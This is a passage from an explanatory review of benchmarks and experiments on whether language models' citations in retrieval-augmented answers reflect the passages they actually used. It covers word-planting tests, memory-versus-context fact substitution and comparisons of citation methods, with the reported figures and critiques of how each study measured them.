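| Dataset | Material | Documents required | Where the answer appears word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepliQA | Questions on documents that people wrote to be new to models | 1 | In that document |
| BoolQ-M | Yes-or-no questions on passages with invented names in place of real ones | 1 | Nowhere |
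| MuSiQue | Questions that link two to four facts from Wikipedia | 2 to 4 | In the last document of the chain |
| NeoQA | Multiple-choice questions on invented news events | 2 | In the last document for linked facts, nowhere for time spans |

The tests covered 18 models from five families. The prompt included three worked examples and, for MuSiQue, an instruction to cite all the paragraphs needed to verify the answer. The first four columns of figures below give filtered recall for some of the models. The last column, calculated from the published counts, gives the share of correct MuSiQue answers that did not cite every required document.

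| Model | RepliQA | BoolQ-M | MuSiQue | NeoQA | Correct MuSiQue answers with incomplete citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 87.0 | 93.8 | 30% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8 | 99.9 | 76.1 | 81.4 | 52% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.6 | 100 | 74.2 | 91.1 | 54% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.2 | 98.8 | 49.1 | 61.4 | 88% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.4 | 44.6 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 100% |

When one document is enough, all but the smallest models cite almost perfectly, and every model with more than 3 billion parameters scored over 95 on both single-document datasets. Every model did worse on MuSiQue, where larger models didn't always score higher. Llama-3.3-70B scored below the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, which scored 54.3. GPT-5.2 had an average recall of 87.0, but almost one in three of its correct answers failed to cite a required document. Stronger models released since then may leave out fewer.

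Models rarely gave an answer with no citations. Usually they cited something relevant but omitted other required sources. On the MuSiQue questions where its citations were incomplete, GPT-5.2 gave one citation fewer than required on average, and Llama-3.3-70B gave 1.3 fewer. Of the citations they gave, 89% and 85% were right, respectively. In the coup example, the typical failure would therefore be to cite only document 4.

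Wrong citations were a larger part of the problem on NeoQA, where only 66.5% of Llama-3.3-70B's citations were correct in the cases that fell short. Telling models to cite more might not help much. Models that came closer to the required number of citations tended to be less precise, and for most models outside the GPT family, the first citation was more reliable than the last.

### Why the earlier documents go missing

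In a question that links several facts, only the last document contains the answer. On average, 97% of the words in a MuSiQue answer appear in that document, compared with 7% to 12% in the earlier documents in the chain and 10% in the irrelevant ones. The words of the answer therefore don't help distinguish an earlier document from an irrelevant one. Filtered recall is also highest for the last document and drops sharply for the earlier ones.

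This looks like word matching, which models don't always need in order to cite well. Most models cited the right BoolQ-M passage almost every time, even though the answer "yes" doesn't appear in the passages. NeoQA's time-span questions are more informative because they ask how much time passed between two events reported in separate articles, so neither article contains the answer. Most models cited the required articles more completely for these questions than for questions whose answer appeared in one article.

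Buchmann and Gurevych suggest that an exact match biases the model towards the document that contains it over the others. They didn't test this directly, for example by rewording the last document to remove the match. Ordinary citing habits could also contribute. A person who writes the date of a coup would normally cite the report of the coup but not a source for the name of the capital. A model trained on human writing could have learned this habit and followed it even when the prompt asks for every document.

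### Did the model read the document it left out?

Buchmann and Gurevych take a correct answer as a sign that the model found the information it needed. If they are right, the model used documents that it failed to cite. But CiteControl records only the answer and the citations, and a model could reach the right answer without using those documents.

The model might have memorized the date of the coup. It might have memorized only that Kinshasa is the capital, in which case it needs only document 4, and citing that document alone accurately reflects what it used. CiteControl still counts this as a failure, because it requires the documents a reader needs even when the model has already memorized the relevant facts. Or, if only one of the 20 documents mentions a coup, the model might copy the date from it without working out which city the question refers to.

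To see how much memory could explain, Buchmann and Gurevych asked five of the models the same questions without any documents. These are the scores for GPT-5.2:

| Dataset | With documents | Without documents |
|---|---|---|
| RepliQA | 88.2 | 16.0 |
| BoolQ-M | 90.6 | 45.2 |
| MuSiQue | 75.8 | 36.0 |
| NeoQA | 96.1 | 46.7 |

On MuSiQue, memory could account for up to about half of GPT-5.2's score and roughly a third of Llama-3.3-70B's, which fell from 37.9 to 12.0.

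They then tested whether models cite worse when they already know the answer. They counted a MuSiQue question as known to a model if the model scored above 0.7 on it without documents, and as unknown if it scored below 0.3. On MuSiQue, models cited more completely when they knew the answer, although the researchers had expected worse citations because the models would have less need for the documents. On RepliQA and BoolQ-M, the effect differed from model to model.

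This is good evidence that remembering the final answer isn't the main cause of the missing citations, but weaker evidence about remembering the steps in between. A model that knows the capital of the Congo but not the date of the coup would count as not knowing the answer, even though it doesn't need document 2. Questions a model can answer unaided may also be easier in general, and that alone could improve the citations.

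NeoQA uses invented events, so a model can't fill in the intermediate steps from memory. Most models still cited the article containing the answer more reliably than the earlier one. However, GPT-5.2 picked the right option 46.7% of the time without seeing any article, compared with about 17% for random guessing among six options, so something in the questions or the options must give the answer away fairly often.

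Models therefore probably read many of the documents they fail to cite, but CiteControl can't show this for any particular answer. Citention, a companion repair method, recovers some of the missing documents by combining a model's own citations with its attention weights and search results. This is consistent with the model having read those documents, but doesn't prove it. A direct test would be to remove the uncited document and see whether the answer changes.

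### Good answers and poor citations in long texts

Other benchmarks show the same gap between answers and citations. *L-CiteEval* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models from 2024 on 2,080 examples, most with between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens of text. It lengthened the documents for existing test questions with unrelated material, excluding any padding that shared more than five named people, places or other entities with the original. It scored answers with the usual measure for each task and citations with an entailment checker. Citation F1 below is the harmonic mean of citation precision and recall.

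| Model | Multi-document questions: answer recall | Citation F1 | Summaries: overlap with reference | Citation F1 | Finding a planted fact: overlap with reference | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4 | 56.1 | 20.2 | 41.6 | 96.3 | 82.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.4 | 50.7 | 22.3 | 27.9 | 94.6 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2-57B | 57.5 | 13.6 | 23.0 | 3.2 | 94.2 | 15.8 |

Qwen2-57B looks slightly better than GPT-4o when judged by its summaries, but its citations are almost worthless. Tang and colleagues conclude from such gaps that open models rely heavily on what they learned in training. In the planted-fact task, however, the model has to find information that the experimenters inserted into a long text, so memory is an unlikely source. Qwen2-57B usually reproduced this information but still failed to cite the right passage. This suggests a different explanation, that the model read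 the passage and got its number wrong. Poor citations are just as compatible with this explanation as with answering from memory.

Tang and colleagues give a clear example of a model answering from memory. They inserted a false statement that Paris is part of Antarctica and asked Llama-3.1-8B which continent Paris is in. It answered Europe and cited the passage that places Paris in Antarctica. They show two cases in which a model gave the remembered fact instead of the planted one, but they don't say how common such cases are.

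They also used GPT-4o's results to sort the questions into easy, medium and hard. On questions about stories, Llama-3.1-70B's answer recall fell from 94.2 on the easy questions to 24.6 on the hard ones, while its citation F1 rose from 43.8 to 58.8. Across tasks, citation quality showed no clear trend as difficulty increased.

CiteControl found that better answers and better citations went together across models and datasets, with a correlation of 0.745. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the L-CiteEval result, because the two citation scores measure different things. L-CiteEval's score, like ALCE's, can give full marks to the citations of a wrong answer, while CiteControl's leaves wrong answers out.

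Longer source text hurt citations more than answers in one set of multi-document questions. As the text grew from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-70B's answer recall fell by 4 points and its citation F1 fell by 18. GPT-4o's citation F1 fell by only 2 points.

Tang and colleagues tested whether a model's citations match the passages that receive the most attention. Attention is the mechanism by which a model gives more weight to some parts of its input than to others as it writes. For two models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, they compared the number of correct citations in an answer with the number of correct passages among those that received the most attention. The correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.90. Tang and colleagues suggest that citations can therefore help verify whether a model is answering from the text.

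The measurement doesn't fully support that claim. They recorded attention as the model wrote each citation, so a post-rationalised citation could produce the same pattern.

### Sorting the failures by hand

In *MMLONGCITE*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of test to page images, photographs and video frames, with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. They scored 28 models, using GPT-5.2 as the judge. On tasks that involved finding a particular image or passage in a long input, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 51.2 for correctness and 17.9 for citation F1. On questions that combined several sources, the small model Gemma-4-E4B scored higher for its citations (67.9) than for its answers (42.8).

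Three annotators then sorted 120 failures from each of two models into six categories:

| Failure | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, at least one correct citation | 48.3% | 77.5% |
| Wrong answer, all citations irrelevant | 20.0% | 7.5% |
| Right answer, invented or irrelevant citations | 17.5% | 9.2% |
| More than three citations in a sentence | 8.3% | 3.3% |
| No citations, or citations in the wrong format | 5.8% | 2.5% |

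The last row combines two categories. The percentages are shares of failures, not of all answers. Misreading rose from 48.3% to 77.5% of failures because the larger model made fewer mistakes of other kinds. The increase doesn't mean that it misread its evidence more often.

The third row is the closest to what Buchmann and Gurevych call citation failure. Zhou and colleagues think these answers probably came from memory or guesswork. But the annotators had only the finished answers, so they couldn't distinguish a guess from an answer by a model that read image 12 and cited image 21. The scheme also has no obvious place for a right answer that cites only one of two required sources, which was the most common failure in CiteControl.

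A further experiment suggests that matching information to its source number is a separate skill from using it to answer questions. Zhou and colleagues combined every four images into one large picture, so the model had to work out which part of the picture to cite. On questions linking facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs shown as images, Qwen3-VL-30B's correctness fell only from 61.7 to 54.8, while its citation F1 fell from 59.4 to 19.0. With 16 images to a picture, correctness was 56.1 and citation F1 was 33.8. Some of the correct answers may have come from memory, since the facts are on Wikipedia.

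Letting a model reason before it answers can widen the gap between correctness and citation recall. With reasoning switched on, MiMo-VL-7B-RL's correctness on single-source questions rose from 55.3 to 61.6, while its citation recall dropped from 46.0 to 33.1. But GLM-4.6V improved on both measures for the same questions.

Zhou and colleagues also looked for cases where a model attended to evidence but didn't cite it. They found some in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but its correctness in those cases was only 38.9. Most of these answers had more wrong with them than a missing citation, so they give little support to the idea that the model used the evidence successfully.

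### Better citations without better answers

If citing and answering are partly separate skills, a method could improve one while leaving the other unchanged or even making it worse. *C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a comparison of citation methods on the three ALCE datasets, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. When given the top five documents and told to cite them, the model averaged 35.3 for citation F1 and 22.1 for correctness. With short extracts instead, citation F1 rose to 48.5 but correctness fell to 11.6. Ranking by citations alone would put the second method well ahead, although its correctness score was about half as high.

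The extracts seem to have made it easy to match a claim to its source but left out facts that a full answer needed. Yu and colleagues suspect that citation markers disrupt the writing patterns a model learned in training and draw its attention from the content to symbols. That can't explain the difference between the two conditions, because the model had to write markers in both.

Their explanation better fits another of their results. The model's answers were less correct when they trained it on answers with citations than when they trained it without them.

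Asking for citations in a prompt can improve a model's answers, so a citation test can change the behaviour it measures. In tests by Tang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B's answer recall on multi-document questions was 68.8 when it had to cite and 55.0 when it didn't. GPT-4o gained about two points. The requirement to cite may make a model look for evidence it would otherwise have skipped.

C2-Cite is a method meant to improve citations and answers together. A model normally treats a citation marker such as [1] as a generic symbol. Yu and colleagues replace the marker's internal representation with the average of the representations of all tokens in the cited document, so that the marker carries some of the document's meaning. Compared with ordinary training on the same data, their best version raised average citation F1 from 32.8 to 53.2 and correctness from 22.1 to 24.3. On QAMPARI, whose questions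 have long lists of correct answers, citation F1 rose from 25.6 to 29.6 but correctness fell from 16.0 to 13.8. The averages show that citations can improve without making answers less correct, though most of the improvement was in the citations.

### Citing during or after writing

Another way to treat citing as a separate skill is to make it a separate step. Saxena and colleagues compared four methods that write citations along with the answer and four that add them to a finished draft, nearly all of them using Llama-3.1-8B. They report coverage, the share of the known correct citations that appear in the response, and citation correctness, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. These are the results for the most advanced method of each kind:

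| Dataset | During writing: coverage | During writing: correctness | Afterwards: coverage | Afterwards: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 37% | 21% | 75% | 42% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 65% | 12% | 78% | 12% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 97% | 27% | 99% | 26% |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 27% | 94% | 74% | 75% |

Adding citations afterwards gave higher coverage on every dataset, though the difference on scientific papers was tiny. The only clear advantage of citing during writing was higher correctness on FEVER. Two university library staff members checked 100 responses for each method and dataset. The cited sources backed every claim in 78% of the responses with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations added during writing. Fabricated citations, or citations to sources outside the reference set, appeared in 37% and 41% of responses, respectively.

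The FEVER figures are hard to reconcile with the definitions. Saxena and colleagues define coverage and recall in almost the same words, but if recall were 27%, the harmonic mean of precision and recall could not exceed 43%, even with perfect precision. Coverage must therefore measure something other than recall.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The advanced method that adds citations after answering searches for evidence repeatedly and verifies each citation, and those steps could explain much of its lead. In some cases, access to search made a bigger difference than timing. On FEVER, it raised the correctness of citations written along with the answer from 27% to 77%.

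In CiteControl, Buchmann and Gurevych tested a simpler version of citing after answering. They gave a search tool called Dragon the question and the correct answer and had it rank the 20 documents. Its recall on MuSiQue was 70.4, higher than the filtered recall of 13 of the 18 models. Dragon had the advantage of always receiving the right answer, and it also cited as many documents as the score allows, while the models tended to cite fewer. A search like this could add the missing document about Kinshasa to the citations, whether or not the model had read it.

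## Does the citation move when words are planted in another passage?

Buchmann and Gurevych suspect that models are drawn to cite passages that share words with the answer. An experimenter can test this by copying words from the answer into a different passage, asking the question again and checking which passage the model cites.

### Four words in a plot summary

Khan and Bhuyan report a case from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. When asked who plays the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*, the model answered Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from a Wikipedia article about Ledger that confirms it. Passage 4 was a plot summary of "Christmas with the Joker", an episode of a Batman cartoon, and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film.

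Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from the model's own sentence, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of passage 4 and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still in its input and still supported the claim.

The general procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from numbered passages and cites them.
2. The experimenter copies a few words of one claim to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for that claim.
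3. The model answers the same question again with the edited passage in its input.
4. The experimenter finds the same claim in the new answer and checks whether it now cites the edited passage.

The copied words are too few to state the claim, and the passage that supports the claim is still available. A model that chose its citations by meaning should therefore not cite the edited passage. Wallat and colleagues devised the test because their definition of faithfulness implies that irrelevant additions should not change citations.

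### The original test on Command R+

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, Cohere's 104-billion-parameter model, on 1,444 questions from Natural Questions (NQ), giving it the five best-matching chunks of Wikipedia for each question. Command R+ attaches each citation to a span of words, usually about four tokens long, and the researchers planted these spans.

The researchers planted the words in three kinds of document: random documents retrieved for other questions, documents the model had predicted to be relevant but never cited, and documents it had cited for a different statement in the same answer.

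| Planted in | Cases | Original words reappeared | Planted document cited | Share of cases where the words reappeared | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random document | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% | 9% |
| A relevant but uncited document | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% | 39% |
| A document cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% | 35% |

The paper reports the 12%, 57% and 55%. The last column is calculated from the same counts but also includes the cases in which the model's new answer no longer contained the original words. Wallat and colleagues discarded those cases because the new answer had no matching statement whose citations they could compare.

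In one example, the model answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky* and cited documents 1 and 2. Wallat and colleagues then added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and the model cited that passage as well as documents 1 and 2. The test counts adding a bad citation the same way as replacing the original ones.

The paper's abstract says that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, a broader claim than the experiment supports. The 57% is how often the model cited a planted document under conditions designed to make it do so. The experiment didn't measure how many of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful, a point Abbas and colleagues also make about the top of the range.

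The model cited relevant documents with planted words far more often than random documents with planted words, which suggests that word matching is only part of the explanation. If the model matched only the planted words, it should have cited both kinds about equally often. A passage about *Rocky* with "Carl Weathers" added looks much more like evidence than a passage about Nixon with the same addition.

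So some of the edited documents may actually have supported the claim. To check, Wallat and colleagues took the cases in which the model had cited a planted document and asked the question again with fewer documents. With only the planted document, the model produced the original statement in 14% to 21% of cases, depending on the kind of document. With all the documents it had originally cited for the statement, it did so in 30% to 41% of cases, calculated from the counts. They conclude that most of the planted documents did not contain the claim.

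Both results surprised the researchers, who had expected the model to produce almost no statements again from the planted documents and more from the original ones. For relevant but uncited documents, the model produced the statement 57 times from the planted document alone, about half as often as from the original sources (111 times). It may have recalled the answer from memory or taken the planted words as a hint. No condition tested the model without documents, so the check can't show how often memory alone would have been enough.

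### The same input without the planted words

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with about 500 questions from each of four datasets. Their prompt required exactly one citation at the end of every sentence. Qwen doesn't mark which words a citation belongs to, so they planted the claim's longest run of four consecutive words, measured in characters. They identified the claim in the new answer as the sentence that shared the most words with the original, as long as the overlap met a minimum.

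These are the results when they planted the words in a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited:

| Dataset | Source of the passages | Claims tested | Claims citing the planted passage | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Wikipedia | 371 | 52 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 319 | 29 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 433 | 64 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 864 | 25 | 2.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as roughly one citation in seven. That fits NQ and HAGRID, but QAMPARI's figure is about one in eleven, and the three together come to 13%, or about one in eight. Unlike the other datasets, RAGTruth uses web text and produces longer answers, and Khan and Bhuyan can't say which difference accounts for its low rate. A figure from one dataset is therefore a poor guide to a model's behaviour on another.

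Their main improvement to the method is a control run without the planted words. A model might cite the chosen passage even if nobody had planted anything in it, so they subtract that rate:

attributable rate = share citing the passage with the planted words − share citing it without them

For the passages in the table, the control rate is zero by design. Removing the four words restores the original input exactly. The model always chose its most probable next token, so it would repeat its original answer, in which the claim did not cite the passage. The rates in the table therefore need no correction.

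A control matters more when the experimenter plants words in a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. Suppose an answer's first sentence cites passage 1 and its second cites passage 3. The experimenter copies words from the first sentence into passage 3, then checks whether the new answer cites passage 3 anywhere. It probably will, because the second sentence already cited passage 3 before the words were added.

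On NQ, planting the words lowered the rate at which answers cited the planted passage, from 69 of 69 such cases to 58 of 69 (84%), perhaps because editing the input changed some of the answers. The 84% is therefore not evidence that models cite whatever contains the right words.

The result looks quite different if only the sentence that matches the original claim counts:

| Where the words went (NQ) | Which citations count | With planted words | Without them | Attributable rate |
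|---|---|---|---|---|
| A retrieved passage the answer did not cite | Matching sentence | 52/371 | 0/371 | +14.0 points |
| A passage from another question | Matching sentence | 40/371 | 0/371 | +10.8 points |
| A passage cited for another sentence | Anywhere in the answer | 58/69 | 69/69 | −15.9 points |
| A passage cited for another sentence | Matching sentence | 9/69 | 0/69 | +13.0 points |

The +13.0-point figure comes from few questions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.5 to 22.5 points. RAGTruth has far more cases of this kind, and its equivalent rate is 10.6 points, with an interval from 7.9 to 13.5.

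Planting words in a passage from another question changes two things at once, the passage and the words in it, so this test needed its own control run. Across all models and datasets, the control answers cited the unrelated passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

### Which of the original figures does this affect?

Wallat and colleagues had no control run, so all three of their percentages are raw rates. Their 55% for documents cited for something else and the 58 out of 69 both come from documents that the answer already cited. But Wallat and colleagues counted a planted document only if the model cited it for the statement they had copied. Their 55% is therefore more like the 9 out of 69, where the control rate was zero, and the 100% control rate for the 58 out of 69 doesn't apply to it.

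Random variation between runs could still have inflated the 55% and the 57%. Wallat and colleagues mention "the inherent instability of language generation", and if Command R+'s citations vary when it gets the same input, it would sometimes have cited the chosen document for that statement without any planting. The control rate would then be above zero, and a second run on the unedited input would have measured it.

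The 12% for random documents probably needs little correction, since the models in the later study almost never cited an unrelated passage that had no planted words. This evidence is indirect because Command R+ was not among those models.

Khan and Bhuyan also object to discarding the cases in which the original words did not reappear, an objection that applies to all three figures. In their control runs, the words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers with nothing planted, so their reappearance doesn't show that planting had any effect. Wallat and colleagues used the words only to match statements between the two answers, which is reasonable. But if planting makes the model more likely to repeat the words and cite the planted document, keeping only those cases raises the rate. Counting the discarded cases as ones in which the model did not cite the planted document gives the 9%, 39% and 35%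 in the earlier table.

Even 39% is well above Qwen's 14.0% on the same set of questions, but the gap doesn't show that Qwen cites more faithfully, because the tests differed. Command R+ can attach several citations to a statement, so it can add a planted document to the ones it already cites, as it did with the Nixon passage. Qwen could give only one citation per sentence, so it had to drop its original citation to cite the planted passage. Wallat and colleagues also planted words in documents that Command R+ had judged relevant, while Khan and Bhuyan used retrieved passages that Qwen had left uncited, whether or not they were relevant.

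### Does training for correct answers help?

Khan and Bhuyan wanted to know whether a model that learns to answer correctly also learns to cite faithfully. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three search agents that other researchers had built from it using reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model tries out answers and an automatic check rewards the good ones. All four share the same starting weights, so any difference in how they cite comes from the later training.

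For Search-R1 and ReSearch, the reward depends on the final answer. *R-Search* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also rewards correct formatting and evidence. To score the evidence, the agent copies out the text it identifies as relevant, and a second model answers the question from that text alone. The agent gets a higher reward if the second model's answer is right. This encourages the agent to find text that supports the answer, but it doesn't test whether the agent used that text itself or whether the citation beside a sentence is correct.

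These are the percentages of claims that cited the planted passage, when Khan and Bhuyan planted words in a passage the answer had not cited:

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

No agent showed a detectable improvement. Search-R1 and ReSearch were sometimes above the original model and sometimes below it, but none of their differences was statistically significant. R-Search did worse than the original model on all four datasets, but only the 3-point increase on RAGTruth was significant. When the words were planted in unrelated passages, none of R-Search's increases was significant.

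The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points, which is large compared with the rates. A 7-point drop would have halved the rate on NQ and was impossible on RAGTruth, where the original model's rate was only 2.9%.

The confidence intervals for the individual comparisons are more informative. On HAGRID, none of them includes an improvement of more than 4.9 points, so training is unlikely to have reduced the rate by more than about a third. On NQ, the interval for Search-R1 extends to an improvement of 6.9 points, so training could have nearly halved the rate without the study detecting it.

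Khan and Bhuyan also turned off the agents' searches and gave every model the same five passages. This kept differences in searching from affecting the comparison, but it took the agents out of the setting they were trained for. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the NQ questions, compared with 30% for the original model, possibly because it would normally have searched again. The comparison therefore covers only the questions each model answered in an unfamiliar format, and an agent that chooses its own sources might cite differently.

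The comparison also can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the agents received extra training on search tasks. Separating the two effects would require another model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning.

Still, the result fits what the developers rewarded. An agent that answers correctly but cites the wrong passage loses no reward, so there is little reason to expect its citations to improve.

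### What a moved citation shows

Wallat and colleagues interpret a citation to a planted document as a sign of post-rationalisation. On that view, Qwen's answer that Heath Ledger played the Joker came from its training, and the model then searched for a passage containing matching words.

But Qwen could also have learned the answer from passage 1 and then chosen the citation number by matching words, in which case only the citation would be wrong. This is realistic because *How Do LLMs Cite?* found evidence in another small model that the decision to cite can happen in parallel with producing the answer and rely on matching names.

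The model may have treated the planted words as evidence. After the edit, passage 4 described the Joker and ended with "Heath Ledger plays the". The prompt told the model to answer using only the passages, so citing passage 4 could count as following that instruction, as Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge. They haven't checked a sample of cases by hand to see how often this reading applies.

It may apply fairly often on NQ. For 37% of the NQ questions, all five passages came from the same document, so the planted passage was often already about the right subject. Four words from the answer could then come close to stating the claim, especially if the rest of the passage made clear what they referred to.

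The citation would move under any of these explanations, so the test shows that a few copied words can change which passage a model cites, but not that the answer came from memory. The test is also weak evidence about the original citation, because Qwen may well have taken the answer from the Ledger article, which it cited before the edit.

The evidence for word matching has gaps too. Khan and Bhuyan always put the words at the end of a passage, so their position may have contributed to the effect. Their control removes the planted words rather than replacing them with four unrelated ones, so it can't show whether any odd text at the end of a passage attracts citations. Wallat and colleagues point out that their test assumes an irrelevant insertion doesn't change how the model reaches its answer. Checking that would require examining the model's internal states.

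An unchanged citation doesn't prove that the model used the passage, either. A model could answer from memory, compare the passages by meaning and cite the one that supports its answer. Its citations would pass the planting test every time but still be post-rationalised. The 86% of NQ claims that did not cite the planted passage could include many such cases. Abbas and colleagues write that the planting test detects unsupported citations, while replacing a fact in the passages shows whether the model answered without using them.

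This matters for Khan and Bhuyan's proposal to use the test in training. A developer would plant words from a model's answer in an uncited passage, run the model again and penalise it if the citation moved to that passage. The penalty would take little compute and wouldn't need a second model as a judge. It would probably make copied words less likely to change the citation, but a model could still answer from memory and avoid the penalty by checking the passages more carefully afterwards.

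## Did the answer come from the passage or from memory? Tests that replace a fact

Abbas and colleagues test whether the answer itself came from the passages by replacing a number in them with a false one, asking the question again and checking which number the model reports. They call this counterfactual value substitution.

One test question asked when Apple made the first iPhone. The correct year is 2007, but the edited passages gave 1967. Qwen2.5-7B answered that the phone came out on June 29, 1967, and cited passages 2 and 4. The model could hardly have learned the false year in training, so it must have taken it from the passages. The answer is wrong, but the citations correctly show where it came from.

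Another question was who plays Snowman in the film *Smokey and the Bandit*. The edited passages gave the film's year as 1952, but the same model still wrote 1977, named the actor Jerry Reed and cited three passages. None of the passages still contained "1977", so Abbas and colleagues count this claim as coming from memory. That label applies only to the year, and the model may well have read Reed's name, the answer to the question, in the passages.

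The procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from numbered passages.
2. The experimenter finds a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages. If it also appears in the question, the experimenter drops the case.
3. The experimenter replaces the number throughout the passages, including their titles.
4. The model answers again. The false number means it used the passages, and the original number means it used its memory. An answer with neither number is undecided.

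The rate is a share of the decided cases:

memory rate = answers with the original number / (answers with the original number + answers with the false number)

### Where the method comes from

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) used the same formula, called the memorization ratio, in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* to study models that answer from memory instead of the passage. They swapped names, places, dates and numbers. In one example, they edited a passage to say that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, and the model still answered Germany.

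They trained T5 models of different sizes on a set of questions and then tested them with edited passages. On questions from the training set, or with answers that appeared in it, the ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest model to at least 50% for the largest. It was much lower when the answer had not appeared in training. In one comparison, it was 1.5% for those questions and 29.5% for the training questions.

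Swapping a single name can leave clues that the passage is false. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a sentence that calls London the capital of the USA and says it has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered Washington D.C. Models usually accepted a false answer when ChatGPT had written a whole passage to support it, which suggests that they rejected the edited passages partly because the editing was clumsy.

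Abbas and colleagues also change one value and leave the rest of the passage as it was. A passage that dates the iPhone to 1967 may still mention other events from the 2000s, so some of the answers they attribute to memory could be responses to those clues.

### How often the models answered from memory

Abbas and colleagues used 800 questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions that need longer answers, with the five best-matching passages for each. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and five sizes of Qwen2.5. Depending on the model, 542 to 613 of the answers contained a number the researchers could edit.

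| Model | Decided claims | From memory | 95% interval | Memory claims with a citation | Passage claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 498 | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% | 1 of 6 | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 417 | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3% | 12 of 27 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 456 | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2% | 36 of 38 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 426 | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2% | 35 of 35 | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 420 | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9% | 50 of 56 | 93% |
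| Llama-3.1-8B | 446 | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4% | 66 of 70 | 98% |

The four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, while the two smallest often left out citations, wherever the claim came from. A citation from any of these models is therefore almost no evidence that the model used the passages.

The rate rises with size in the Qwen family, although only the two smallest models are clearly below the largest. A likely reason is that small models know fewer dates, so they can answer from memory less often. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models false statements about facts such as capitals and book authors, and similarly found that larger models kept to the memorized answer more often. Some of the small models almost never did so when asked who wrote a book, but they couldn't name the author even without a false statement.

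The rate also varies by model family. Llama's is nearly twice that of the similarly sized Qwen2.5-7B, and higher than that of a Qwen model almost twice its size. The wording of the prompt can matter even more. Fouilhé and colleagues changed the share of memorized answers in Qwen3-14B by 95 percentage points by replacing a plain question about a capital with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course". A rate measured with one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the same model's behavior with another.

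Abbas and colleagues think that models larger than the 14 billion parameters they tested might be more affected, but the available evidence on frontier models doesn't support this. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence before a question, such as a wrong name for a film's director. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the models had first given their own answer, Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence about 85% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for ASQA, because the questions were mostly about names and the false sentence had no surrounding passage to contradict it. But they show that size alone doesn't make a model answer from memory when the text contradicts it.

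Qwen2.5-7B's rate also rose with the number of worked examples in the prompt, from 5.4% with none to 8.2% with two (the default) and 12.6% with four. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the examples teach the model to cite, which gives it more citable claims to get wrong. That doesn't explain the increase very well, because the rate counts decided claims whether or not they have a citation. The number of passages made no detectable difference, with rates between 7.7% and 9.3% for one to ten passages.

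Qwen2.5-7B had lower rates on two other datasets, with 4.5% on ELI5, which asks for long explanations, and 2.4% on QAMPARI, which asks for lists. These figures come from only four and three claims, respectively, because few answers contained a number to edit. The method doesn't test claims without numbers.

### A more distant date is easier to reject

By default, the false year was 18 to 40 years from the true one. Abbas and colleagues also tried smaller and larger changes. The last column counts Qwen2.5-14B answers that gave the false year but included an objection to it.

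| Distance from the true year | Qwen2.5-7B, from memory | Qwen2.5-14B, from memory | Qwen2.5-14B, objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% | 43 |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% | 140 |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% | 193 |

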